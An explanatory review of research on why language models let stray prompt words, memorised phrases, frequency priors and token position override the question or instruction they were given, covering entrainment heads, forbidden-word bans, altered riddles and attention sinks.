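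In Liu and Chu's example, the sentence "Paris is part of France" comes before the question "Which country is Tokyo in?" This true but irrelevant sentence makes "France" more probable as an answer. Suppose "France" rises from 0.05% to 2% while "Japan" falls from 95% to 93% (invented numbers). That is a fortyfold increase for "France", or log(2/0.05) = 3.7 nats, but the model still answers "Japan" because "France" would need another 3.8 nats to match it. Entrainment can therefore be strong without changing any answer, and it leads to an override only when the right answer's lead is small enough.

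### What a single random word does

Niu and colleagues built their prompts from a dataset of simple facts, such as countries and their capitals. They put one of four kinds of text before a question and tracked the score of a word from that text. For the question "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are", the prompts looked like this:

| Kind of text | Example | Word tracked |
| --- | --- | --- |
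| Related | On the inside, bananas are white. | white |
| Irrelevant | The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Ottawa |
| Random | Promotion | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | On the inside, bananas are green. | green |

The tests covered GPT-2 XL and four Llama models of up to 13 billion parameters. The tracked word became more probable in every model and with every kind of extra text. Such words typically start with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the extra text could multiply that probability by 10 to 100, an increase of 2.3 to 4.6 nats in log probability.

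The random words are the best evidence that a word can gain probability just by appearing in the prompt. "Promotion" has no bearing on mangoes, and the question repeats nothing that came before it, so an induction head has no earlier match to copy from. The related sentences are weaker evidence because "are" comes before both "white" and the missing answer, so an induction head could also contribute.

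Meaning still affects the size of the shift. False sentences raised the probability of their words more than true ones did. Related sentences could also help the model. Llama-3.1-8B favoured "love" and "football" when given "In Argentina, people speak the language of". When a sentence about Russians speaking Russian came first, it favoured "Spanish".

### Finding the heads with learned switches

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, too many to test every combination. Niu and colleagues instead gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by one or zero, and used training to choose the settings. Training makes small adjustments, which an on/off switch doesn't allow, so each switch has an adjustable number that sets how likely it is to be on. The model runs with each switch fully on or off, but training updates these numbers as if the switches could take any value between zero and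 one. The training objective rewards lowering the stray word's logit relative to the correct answer's and penalizes each head turned off.

For questions about capitals, this procedure picked 36 heads. The researchers then tested them on facts that they had kept out of training:

| | Stray capital's logit, no extra text | Stray capital's logit, with extra text | Correct capital's lead, with extra text |
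| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All heads on | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.69 |
| 36 heads off | 7.87 | 8.01 | 13.20 |

Switching off the heads cut the shift from 4.24 logits to 0.14. It lowered the model's scores by only 0.2 to 3 percentage points on tasks such as correcting spelling or translating from examples, so the heads don't seem to account for much of its general ability to use a prompt.

However, the correct capital was the model's top choice both with and without these heads, so the bias that the ablation removed had hardly changed any answers. The margin between the correct answer and the stray word was smaller for other relations. For the inside colour of fruit, it was only 0.97 logits on average, so the stray word probably scored higher in some cases.

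In one example, the prompt falsely gave Moscow as the capital of Germany and then asked for the capital of Nigeria. "Moscow" became the fourth most likely answer, and "Berlin", which was not in the prompt, became the second. Switching off the heads dropped "Moscow" to 68th and "Berlin" to 53rd, so some of these heads must raise the probability of words associated with the prompt as well as words in it.

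### How often the answer changes

Liu and Chu tested whether extra sentences make models answer wrongly. They studied 26 open models from seven families, and for three of those families they compared the base model with its instruction-tuned version. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Text before "Which country is Tokyo in?" | Gemma-2-9B, base | Gemma-2-9B, tuned | Llama-3.1-8B, base | Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | Mistral-7B, base | Mistral-7B, tuned |
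| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.0 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 67.4 | 80.8 |
| True: "Paris is part of France" | 7.6 | 74.3 | 44.7 | 73.0 | 54.4 | 81.4 |
| False: "Tokyo is part of France" | 29.3 | 69.0 | 22.4 | 55.3 | 38.1 | 64.6 |

The fall from 79.4% to 22.4% for the Llama base model isn't a clean measure of entrainment, because the false sentence makes a claim about Tokyo, the subject of the question. A model that answers "France" may be treating the prompt as a source of information. The true sentence about Paris gives the model no such reason to answer "France", but it still lowered the Llama base model's accuracy by 35 percentage points. That figure includes all wrong answers, not only "France". The Gemma base model did worse after a true sentence than after a false one, which looks more like trouble with the format of the prompt than like copying.

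Instruction tuning greatly reduced the damage. After a false sentence, the tuned models lost 12 to 24 points, against 28 to 57 for the base models. After a true sentence, none of the tuned models lost more than 7 points. Yet their entrainment was about as strong. The shift, averaged over the words of the prompt's sentence, was 2.32 nats in tuned Gemma and 2.42 in the base model, and in Llama it was slightly larger after tuning.

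Those averages measure how much more likely the model becomes to repeat the whole sentence, so part of the shift comes from ordinary pattern completion. Once the model has written "Paris is part", an induction head can match those words to the earlier "Paris is part of France" and complete the sentence. Niu's use of random words excludes this effect.

Liu and Chu also compared 20 models of different sizes from four families. On a set of opinion questions, the shift fell from 3.91 nats in the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 3.35 in the largest, with 32 billion. The largest model still made each word of the sentence about 28 times as probable on average, compared with 50 times for the smallest. False sentences about the subject of a question gained slightly more in larger models, as did sentences that weren't in the prompt but resembled the one that was. Liu and Chu suggest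 that small models rely more on repeating words, while larger ones pick up the prompt's topic and style. The later section on model size discusses whether entrainment follows a regular scaling law.

### Whether each relation has its own heads

When Niu and colleagues repeated their search for other relations, they found a different set of heads each time, from 30 for countries and languages to 110 for products and companies. They concluded that entrainment heads are specific to a relation. A developer who wanted to switch them off would then need to know in advance what kind of fact a prompt might contain.

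Liu and Chu ran 16 such searches in each of six models and kept the heads selected in at least half of the searches. These heads made up 2% to 4% of the total.

| Heads switched off | Average shift (nats) | Accuracy without extra text | Accuracy after a true, irrelevant sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random, same number as shared | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Shared | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |
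| Specific to the relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |

The shared heads account for almost half of the entrainment, and removing them reduces accuracy only slightly. But removing them also recovers only about 4 of the 17 points lost to the extra sentence. The Gemma base model distorts that figure because it hardly recovered, while the other five models recovered a little under half of the loss. Removing the relation-specific sets almost eliminated entrainment but did more damage to ordinary answers.

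Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, tested the question more directly. Their prompts put a true sentence before a parallel one, as in "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is". They searched Llama-3.1-8B for the 80 most influential heads on each of 19 kinds of relation, such as tasks and their tools or animals and their classes, and again on a mixture of them. They then measured how much of the correct answer's lost lead each set of heads restored.

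Switching off the set of heads from the mixture restored 1.46 times the loss on average, while switching off sets from the tested relation itself restored 1.40 times. Values above one mean that the correct answer ended up further ahead than it had been without the stray sentence. Switching off heads that the separate searches rarely chose restored only 0.08 of the loss.

A set of heads found for one relation still worked best on that relation, and slightly better on related relations than on unrelated ones. Zheng and Shi therefore describe a shared core with additions for particular relations. They report that 75 of the 80 heads from the mixture also appeared in at least one of the 19 separate searches, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because random choice alone would produce about 63. The average overlap is more convincing. On average, a separate search shared 33 heads with the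 mixture's set, compared with about six expected by chance.

This largely resolves the disagreement with Niu and colleagues. Different searches return different sets, but much of each set's effect comes from heads that recur across relations. Zheng and Shi suspect that a search on a single relation also picks up heads the model needs to recall that kind of fact, which would explain why relation-specific sets do more damage. They found a similar pattern in two other models of about the same size. Their results cover only the 76% of test prompts in which the stray sentence cut the correct answer's lead by at least half a logit. Because the sentence frame repeats, the 80 heads may also include induction heads.

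All these experiments set a stray word against a fact the model has learned. None of the prompts included an instruction to ignore the extra sentence, so the results don't show whether such an instruction would reduce what the heads contribute. Adding one and measuring the same heads again could answer this.

### Instructions that name the forbidden word

An instruction such as "do not mention Paris" comes closer to a direct test, because it both puts a word in the prompt and forbids it. If entrainment outweighed the ban, the instruction would make the model more likely to mention Paris, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

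In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a system message that forbade one topic and recommended an alternative, such as British universities instead of American ones. Each model then wrote the final reply in conversations designed to lead towards the forbidden topic. GPT-4 judged whether the reply mentioned that topic.

| Model | Mentions without the ban | Mentions with the ban |
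| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenHermes-7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes-13B | 34% | 34% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |
| OpenHermes-7B after extra training | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes-13B after extra training | 34% | 15% |

Castricato and colleagues described the problem as one where naming a topic makes a model more likely to mention it. Only OpenHermes-7B behaved that way, by 3 percentage points with a margin of error of 1.3. More often, the ban did too little to prevent mentions. Some users in these conversations asked directly about the forbidden topic, and the judge counted any mention, so a refusal that named the topic could have counted as a failure. Further training with DPO on pairs of replies, one that mentioned the topic and one rewritten to avoid it, roughly halved the mentions, even for topics not in the training pairs.

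*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) measured how probable a forbidden word was in nine open models after the instruction "do not mention X" and up to 1,024 tokens of other text. The word was generally more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest stretch of text, although GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, showed little or no difference. The researchers call this a rebound, and they traced at least 80% of it to some 15 to 20 attention heads. But the probability of a word that the prompt had merely mentioned would probably also fall with distance, so this comparison can't show that the ban itself made the word more likely. Another limitation is that five of the nine were base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions.

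*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) provides the missing comparison, but for models' internal states rather than their outputs. A concept was easiest to recover from those states when the prompt simply mentioned it, harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when the prompt left it out. Telling a model to suppress a concept seems to weaken the trace left by naming it, but not erase it.

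### Bans that fail because the word was likely anyway

A forbidden word is often the answer the model would have given without any instruction, so its appearance in the output may not be caused by its appearance in the prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) separated these causes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using 2,500 prompts that each called for a particular word, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". Rana measured the word's probability, then added an instruction not to use it and sampled 16 answers to each prompt.

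The banned word appeared in 5% of the answers when its initial probability was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or above. That is a high failure rate for an explicit instruction, but the task was hard to comply with because the model had to answer in a single word, and "Paris" has no good one-word substitute.

The instruction made the forbidden word more probable in only about 16% of the prompts. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's most probable answer contained the word. The word's probability rose in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. The best evidence here that naming a word can defeat an instruction not to use it comes from 62 failures in which the word's initial probability was below 0.2. In these cases, the instruction raised the probability by 0.41 on average, though selecting cases by their outcome exaggerates that average. They make up only 6% of the prompts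 in which the word started below 0.2.

Most failures involved words that were already likely. In those cases the ban usually lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. For words that started at 0.8 or above, the drop was 0.90 in successes and only 0.19 in failures. In these failures, the model's last feed-forward block added 12.4 logits to the forbidden word, and the attention heads in that layer subtracted 0.8. In the successes, the block added 9.7 and the heads subtracted 1.2. The last layer's increase therefore came from the feed-forward block and not from heads copying the word out of the instruction, although earlier heads could have influenced the block's input. How much the model attended to the forbidden word made almost no difference to the outcome.

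Rana then tested for causation by replacing the model's internal vector at the answer position in a late layer with the one from the run without the ban. In successes, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38, which confirms that the ban had been suppressing the word. In failures, it lowered the probability by up to 0.15, so in those prompts the ban had made the word more likely. Rana sampled the failures as evenly as possible across all starting probabilities, which gave extra weight to the rare cases where the ban backfired.

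Models also give an excluded answer when the prompt never names it. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Entrainment can't be the cause, because "Madrid" isn't in the question.

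Yoon and colleagues found that, in the open models they examined, "not" weakens the heads that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens components that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". The more confident a model was in its original answer, the more often it repeated that answer. This matches Rana's result for likely words and suggests that many of the bans that models break would fail even if the instruction did not name the banned word.

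Larger models may handle negation better in general. *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (Vrabcová, Kadlčík et al., 2025) tested nine models on whether statements with and without "not" followed from a short text. Negation generally reduced accuracy less in larger models. However, the task did not require the models to avoid a word.

### How well recent models obey such bans

Naming the forbidden words now helps far more than it hurts when a model has other ways to answer. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two open models play Taboo in Italian. Players must describe a word without using five obvious clues, and the rules also excluded words with the same root as a forbidden one.

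Gemma 3 4B followed the rules in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list the forbidden words, and in 91.2% when it did. Listing the words raised the rate for GPT-OSS-20B without reasoning from 24.7% to 72.2%. With both reasoning and the list, GPT-OSS-20B reached 97.4%, and the remaining violations were all related forms of a forbidden word rather than the word itself.

Software can also enforce a ban by setting the forbidden tokens' logits to minus infinity before the model picks the next token. With this method, 98.5% of Gemma's descriptions followed the rules. It works only if the developer can list the tokens in advance, and it can block harmless words that begin with the same letters.

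## Familiar phrases and common words against the requested output

In Rana's experiment, most of the bans that failed were on words to which the model already gave a high probability, and it learned those probabilities in pretraining. At each position, training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that ignored the context would get the lowest average penalty by giving every token a probability equal to its overall frequency in the training text. Using the context lowers the penalty further, but frequency remains a sensible fallback when the context provides little information about the next token.

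A model's frequency prior is its tendency to produce words and phrases that were common in its training text. Word frequency and phrase frequency can favor different outputs. For example, "fonder" is a rare word, but it becomes almost certain after "Absence makes the heart grow".

### Neurons that follow word frequency

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied the preference for common words inside Pythia 410M, a small open model whose training text is public. They counted how often each token occurs in that text and compared the counts with the model's predictions. The less certain the model was, the closer its predictions came to the token frequencies.

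They then searched for neurons that contribute to this. A neuron is one unit of a feed-forward block. Its activation depends on the text, and its output weights are fixed. The researchers defined a frequency direction, a list containing each token's log frequency minus the average log frequency over the vocabulary. Adding α times this list to the logits multiplies the odds of one token against another by the ratio of their frequencies raised to the power α. If "others" is 100 times as frequent as "otters", an α of 0.5 makes the odds of "others" against "otters" ten times as high, and an α of −0.5 reduces them to a tenth.

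Stolfo and colleagues replaced the activation of each neuron in the last layer with its average and measured the change in the model's prediction error. They then repeated the measurement while holding the logits fixed along the frequency direction. For a few neurons, much of the effect disappeared the second time, so these neurons work largely by moving the predictions towards or away from the token frequencies. The researchers named them token frequency neurons and also found some in GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model.

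When one of these neurons is more active, it lowers the logits of common tokens and raises those of rare ones, which unexpectedly moves the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies. The researchers infer that the model predicts common tokens more often than their frequency justifies. If so, the neuron partly corrects this bias, much as copy-suppression heads counteract copying.

None of these experiments included an instruction. They identify a mechanism that could favour a common word over a requested one, but they don't show this happening. Token frequency also can't explain why a model completes a saying against instructions. If the request is for "heavy" and the saying ends in "fonder", a preference for common words would favour the requested word, because "heavy" is more common.

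### Ending a saying with a different word

The standard test of that conflict comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 tasks that won prizes, out of 99 submissions. One of them, Memo Trap, has 936 prompts. For example, one prompt is a request for a quote that ends in "heavy", followed by "Absence makes the heart grow". The model's answer is whichever of "heavy" and "fonder" it gives the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. People who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with the intended answer every time.

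In most model families, accuracy fell steadily as training computation grew. GPT-4 scored below 50% and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. They also note a weakness in the task, since a model might choose "fonder" as the start of a longer ending that does finish with "heavy". They propose adding a full stop to each option to rule this out, although the example they print already has one.

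In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the contest's tasks. The largest PaLM model used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Memo Trap.

| Prompt | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction only | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
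| With one solved example | 55.1 | 53.1 | 69.7 | 65.9 |
| With the same example and written reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

With the instruction alone, accuracy falls and then partly recovers as models get larger. Wei and colleagues speculate that each task contains an easier "distractor task", which here is reciting the saying. In their account, small models can do neither task and score near chance, medium-sized models can recite, which makes them wrong more often than guessing would, and the largest models begin to follow the instruction. The smallest PaLM model was trained on only 40 billion tokens, against 780 billion for the others, so the initial fall may come from more training as well as more parameters.

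Performance reversed in this way on six of the 11 tasks, kept getting worse on four and improved throughout on one. On Memo Trap, one of the six, the recovery was only partial, because the largest model was still below chance and did worse than the smallest. One of the four tasks where performance kept getting worse redefined familiar symbols, for example by setting π to 462 and asking for its first digit. Accuracy on it fell from 71.5% in the smallest model to 44.1% in the largest.

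The other two rows of the table show that one solved example more than doubled the 62-billion-parameter model's accuracy, and written reasoning raised it to 90.4%. The model's failures with the plain instruction therefore did not come from an inability to produce the unfamiliar ending. The smallest model's 4.5% with written reasoning probably reflects trouble with the format, since models in that condition had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two.

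Memo Trap gives a clear instruction, but the contest mostly tested base models on it. The results are now old and don't show how current assistants would do on the same prompts.

### Decoding a cipher into unlikely sentences

A prior can also change a model's answer when a fixed rule determines the correct one. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as decoding rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with improbable ones to make a second set, and shuffled the words in each of those sentences to make a third. The decoding rule is the same for all three sets, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly and 13% of the shuffled ones.

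Low accuracy could just mean that unlikely sentences are hard, so McCoy and colleagues also checked what the models wrote instead. They changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, such as "others" to "otters" in a sentence about the need to collaborate. The two words differ by one letter in rot-13 ("bguref" and "bggref"), and GPT-4 wrote "others" instead of "otters". Across the whole set, both models produced the familiar sentence more often than the correct one.

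The researchers explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate output fits the input, and the second is the prior. To use invented numbers, suppose the model's reading of the cipher favours "otters" by 20 to 1, but "others" is 500 times as likely in that sentence. The model then favours "others" by 25 to 1. The prior affects the answer only because the model decodes imperfectly, since a perfect decoder would give every wrong output a fit of zero. McCoy and colleagues claim that this calculation predicts the model's mistakes, not that the model carries it out.

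It also predicts that a model that can hardly decode a cipher will fall back on familiar text. When given a sentence about a doctor of humanities with each letter shifted ten places, GPT-4 wrote the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. A model can also do worse because the task itself is rare. GPT-4 decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of one and 76% with a shift of three, but only 2% with a shift of two, which is rare in online text. Shifts of one and three are common there, the latter because Julius Caesar used it.

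A year later, the same group repeated part of the study on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that o1's accuracy on rot-13 ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The gap was about as wide as GPT-4's, but o1 did nearly as well on the least likely sentences as GPT-4 had done on the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

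Most of the failures on rare tasks disappeared with o1. GPT-4 had scored only 3% at forming a word from the second letters of a list of words, and o1 scored 99.9%. When McCoy and colleagues made the tasks harder, they could still produce a gap between common and rare tasks. For example, o1 was better at sorting words that all began with "i" into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order.

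The same prior may also affect the written reasoning. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) tested step-by-step decoding with all 25 possible shifts, on words at five levels of probability. Reasoning helped considerably, but the answer's probability still influenced the result. In terms of Bayes' rule, each step can improve the fit between the input and the right output, but the model generates the steps with the same preference for likely text.

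### Riddles with the trick removed

In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models for the same habit by writing 149 variants of 25 well-known puzzles. The 11 models they tested included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between October 2024 and May 2025. The best models solved nearly all the originals but did much worse on the variants, often because they gave the solution to the original. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

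In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test of current models. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the trick was no longer needed. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Sunday, because Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, simply because one night has passed. Nine models each answered every riddle ten times, with a one-sentence explanation and without an extended reasoning mode. The researchers also gave the riddles to 100 people.

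In the memorisation test, each model saw the first 40% of each genuine riddle and had to give the rest word for word. The last column gives the share of riddles that the model completed almost exactly.

| Solver | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
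| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |

Every model did worse on the altered riddles, although these are easier for people. In 90.8% of the models' errors on them, the answer relied on a trick that the question no longer called for. An increase of one standard deviation in a model's recall of a particular riddle raised its odds of solving the original by 43% and lowered its odds of solving the altered version by 24%. This connects the errors to memorised text more directly than the drop in average scores does.

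But a model that has memorised a riddle can still answer an altered version correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled the same share of riddles, yet Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered ones and Opus 34.6%. Fascendini and colleagues estimate that Gemini used a trick interpretation on about 3% of the altered riddles and Opus on about 78%. They don't identify what causes the difference.

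A question ending in "How is this possible?" arguably invites the reader to look for a trick. The researchers accept that expecting one may be a rational inference from the training text, but they argue that the models fail to check whether the question needs it. The human results support this, since people saw the same wording and usually gave the plain answer. People did miss about a fifth of the altered riddles, and some of these are awkward, such as one that asks what has keys and can open locks and expects "a locksmith". Awkward questions may therefore explain some of the models' errors, but they hardly explain scores of 35% or 43%.

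By mid-2026, one leading model had almost stopped failing on altered riddles, while two others still failed often, at least when they answered without extended reasoning. That condition matters because reasoning had greatly helped PaLM with altered sayings and o1 with ciphers. But earlier reasoning models also had trouble with altered problems.

### Telling an override from a misreading

A model that gives the stock answer to an altered question may have missed the alteration. In *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this from cases where the model notices the new condition but ignores it. They changed the answers to competition mathematics problems by adding unusual conditions, then had another language model read the first 15 paragraphs of each solution and judge whether the solver had understood the condition. They calculated accuracy only for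 the attempts that passed this check.

The results below are for 34 altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. QwQ-32B is a reasoning model, and Qwen2.5-32B is a conventional model of the same size.

| | Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that registered the condition | 75.6% | 81.8% |
| Correct among those attempts | 59.1% | 49.2% |
| Correct among all attempts | 45.8% | 42.5% |

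These figures imply that QwQ registered the condition but still failed in about 42% of its attempts, and failed without registering it in about 16%. For Qwen2.5, the figures are about 31% and 23%. Misreading therefore accounts for a minority of failures in both models, and a smaller share in QwQ, the reasoning model. The difference between the models is less certain because each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about seven points.

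Some of the remaining failures are ordinary mistakes rather than overrides, since the problems are hard even for a model that accepts the new condition. Jang and colleagues therefore also compared each paragraph of a model's solution with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy changed little until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution, and then dropped sharply. We would expect this pattern if the models had reverted to the familiar solution, but similarity between paragraphs is a rough measure when the two problems share most of their wording.

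In one of their clearer examples, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and solved the rabbit problem that produces the Fibonacci numbers. In another, the prompt included a statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, and the model treated the statement as a typing error. Like the Hermes model that decided its user must have wanted French, these models noticed the conflicting words and then explained them away.

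### When a typing error is the better explanation

Assuming a typing error is often reasonable. A user who writes about collaborating with otters probably meant "others", and McCoy and colleagues point out that such corrections can be desirable. Whether they are depends on the prompt. In another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, models had to repeat a sentence exactly, including mistakes such as "prios" for "priors". Larger models corrected the mistakes more often, and in two model families, further training to follow instructions or please users made this worse. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, but such training may well have rewarded models for giving users what they meant. Because the prompt included an instruction to repeat the sentence exactly and several examples of doing so, a correction in this task is an override, even if correcting mistakes is usually helpful.

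In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the typing-error explanation directly. They collected 158 simple Chinese text problems and changed a phrase in each so that the problem needed a different solution. One problem was to find when two cars would meet if they started 300 kilometres apart and drove towards each other. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other and never meet. The researchers excluded changes that only replaced a number, because models already handled those well.

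They ran every problem again after telling the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow the wording literally. If the models had been correcting supposed errors, this should have restored most of the right answers. The table gives scores out of 100 for some of the models.

| Model | Original problems | Altered problems | Altered problems, with the guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
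| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.5 | 22.7 | 26.3 |
| OpenAI o1 | 86.1 | 29.9 | 41.0 |
| Hunyuan Turbo-S | 86.1 | 19.4 | 17.3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 80.9 | 26.6 | 37.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 77.3 | 26.8 | 35.4 |

Across all the models, the alteration lowered scores by an average of 52 points without the guarantee and 47 with it. Models' assuming a typing error therefore seems to explain only a small part of the drop on average, though a larger part for o1 and GPT-4.5. Reasoning models had no clear advantage on the altered problems. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the scores are weak evidence of how often current models fail.

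The guarantee is also an imperfect test because it affected more than the models' assumptions about typing errors. Gemini 2.0 Pro gained 11 points on the altered problems but fell from 81.9 to 44.4 on the originals. Yan and colleagues found that models often became too literal, for example by questioning what "fair" meant when a problem asked whether a game was fair. About a fifth of the text problems also had no solution, and a model had to say so. A model that expects every question to have an answer could fail these problems without reciting a particular memorised solution.

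## Position and order in the prompt

Copying and the frequency prior depend on which words are involved. The position of a piece of text in the prompt can also change how much influence it has. Sometimes it should, as in a story, where the order of events matters. Position bias occurs when position has an effect but should not, as with the order of the options in a multiple-choice question.

### How the architecture favours some positions

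Language models read from left to right because a rule called the causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Every token can therefore draw on the first one, but fewer can draw on each later token, and the last is available only to itself.

Adding layers strengthens this imbalance. Suppose a text has three tokens, and each spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mix of all three tokens. After the second layer, it is the average of the three vectors from the first layer, but the first of those contains only token 1, and the second is half token 1. Token 1 therefore makes up 61% of the mix, token 2 28% and token 3 11%. A third layer raises token 1's share to 79%.

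Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that in a model made only of attention layers, the first token's share of influence approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. This happens partly because softmax can make an attention weight tiny but never zero, so the first token always keeps some influence on later tokens.

Position encodings, which tell attention heads where tokens stand relative to each other, pull the other way. In one scheme, the model subtracts a penalty *m* from the attention score for every token of distance. A single layer then favours recent tokens. Over *t* layers, Wu and colleagues show that the influence of a token *d* places back is roughly proportional to:

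C(*t* + *d*, *d*) × e^(−*md*)

The first factor, the number of ways to choose *d* items from *t* + *d*, counts the routes through the layers. It grows with distance while the second factor shrinks, so their product peaks at about *d* = *t*/(e^*m* − 1). With 24 layers (*t*) and a penalty (*m*) of 0.1, the most influential token is about 228 places back. Raising the penalty to 0.5 moves the peak to 37 places back. Rotary encoding, which many current models use, has a similar but weaker effect.

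The attention-only theory leaves out the running sum, which preserves the influence of the latest tokens because each token's vector keeps its own content. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) included the running sum and predicted that influence is often U-shaped, high at both ends of the prompt and low in the middle. Across 30 combinations of models and datasets, the average distance between the predicted and measured profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the attention-only theory.

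Researchers disagree about how much of the U comes from training. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) found it in a 24-layer model with random weights, with or without rotary encoding, and found the same overall shape after pretraining. Wu and colleagues trained small networks and found a U only when the training data favoured the first and last positions. But Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change at each position alters the final vector, while Wu and colleagues measured correct answers. The architecture creates a tendency rather than a fixed limit, because a model can learn to retrieve facts from positions that start out with little influence.

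The theory also makes no simple prediction about an early instruction as a conversation grows, because the instruction stays near the beginning of the prompt but gets further from the end, and both positions are favoured.

### Attention sinks

The first token often serves as an attention sink, receiving attention that heads don't need to place on other tokens. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that nearly 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to the first token on a typical prompt.

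One attention head in Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise it attends to the first token, which acts as a sink, and reads a very small vector from it. The head then adds almost nothing to the running sum, so it is in effect inactive.

Heavy attention to the first token, known as an attention sink, limits how far information spreads between tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that changing one word in a prompt affected the other tokens' vectors much more when they removed the special token that normally opens the text. They argue that deep models need sinks to keep different tokens' vectors from becoming too alike. Heavy attention to the first token is therefore weak evidence that its content influences the answer.

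### Why a model stops repeating a word

The circuit that creates the sink also explains the failure that Yona and colleagues studied, in which a model stops repeating a word and starts producing unrelated text.

In Llama 2, heads in the first layer tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has no others to attend to, so it attends to itself, which marks it as the first. One or two neurons in an early feed-forward block detect this mark and add very large values to that token's vector, which then attracts attention in later layers.

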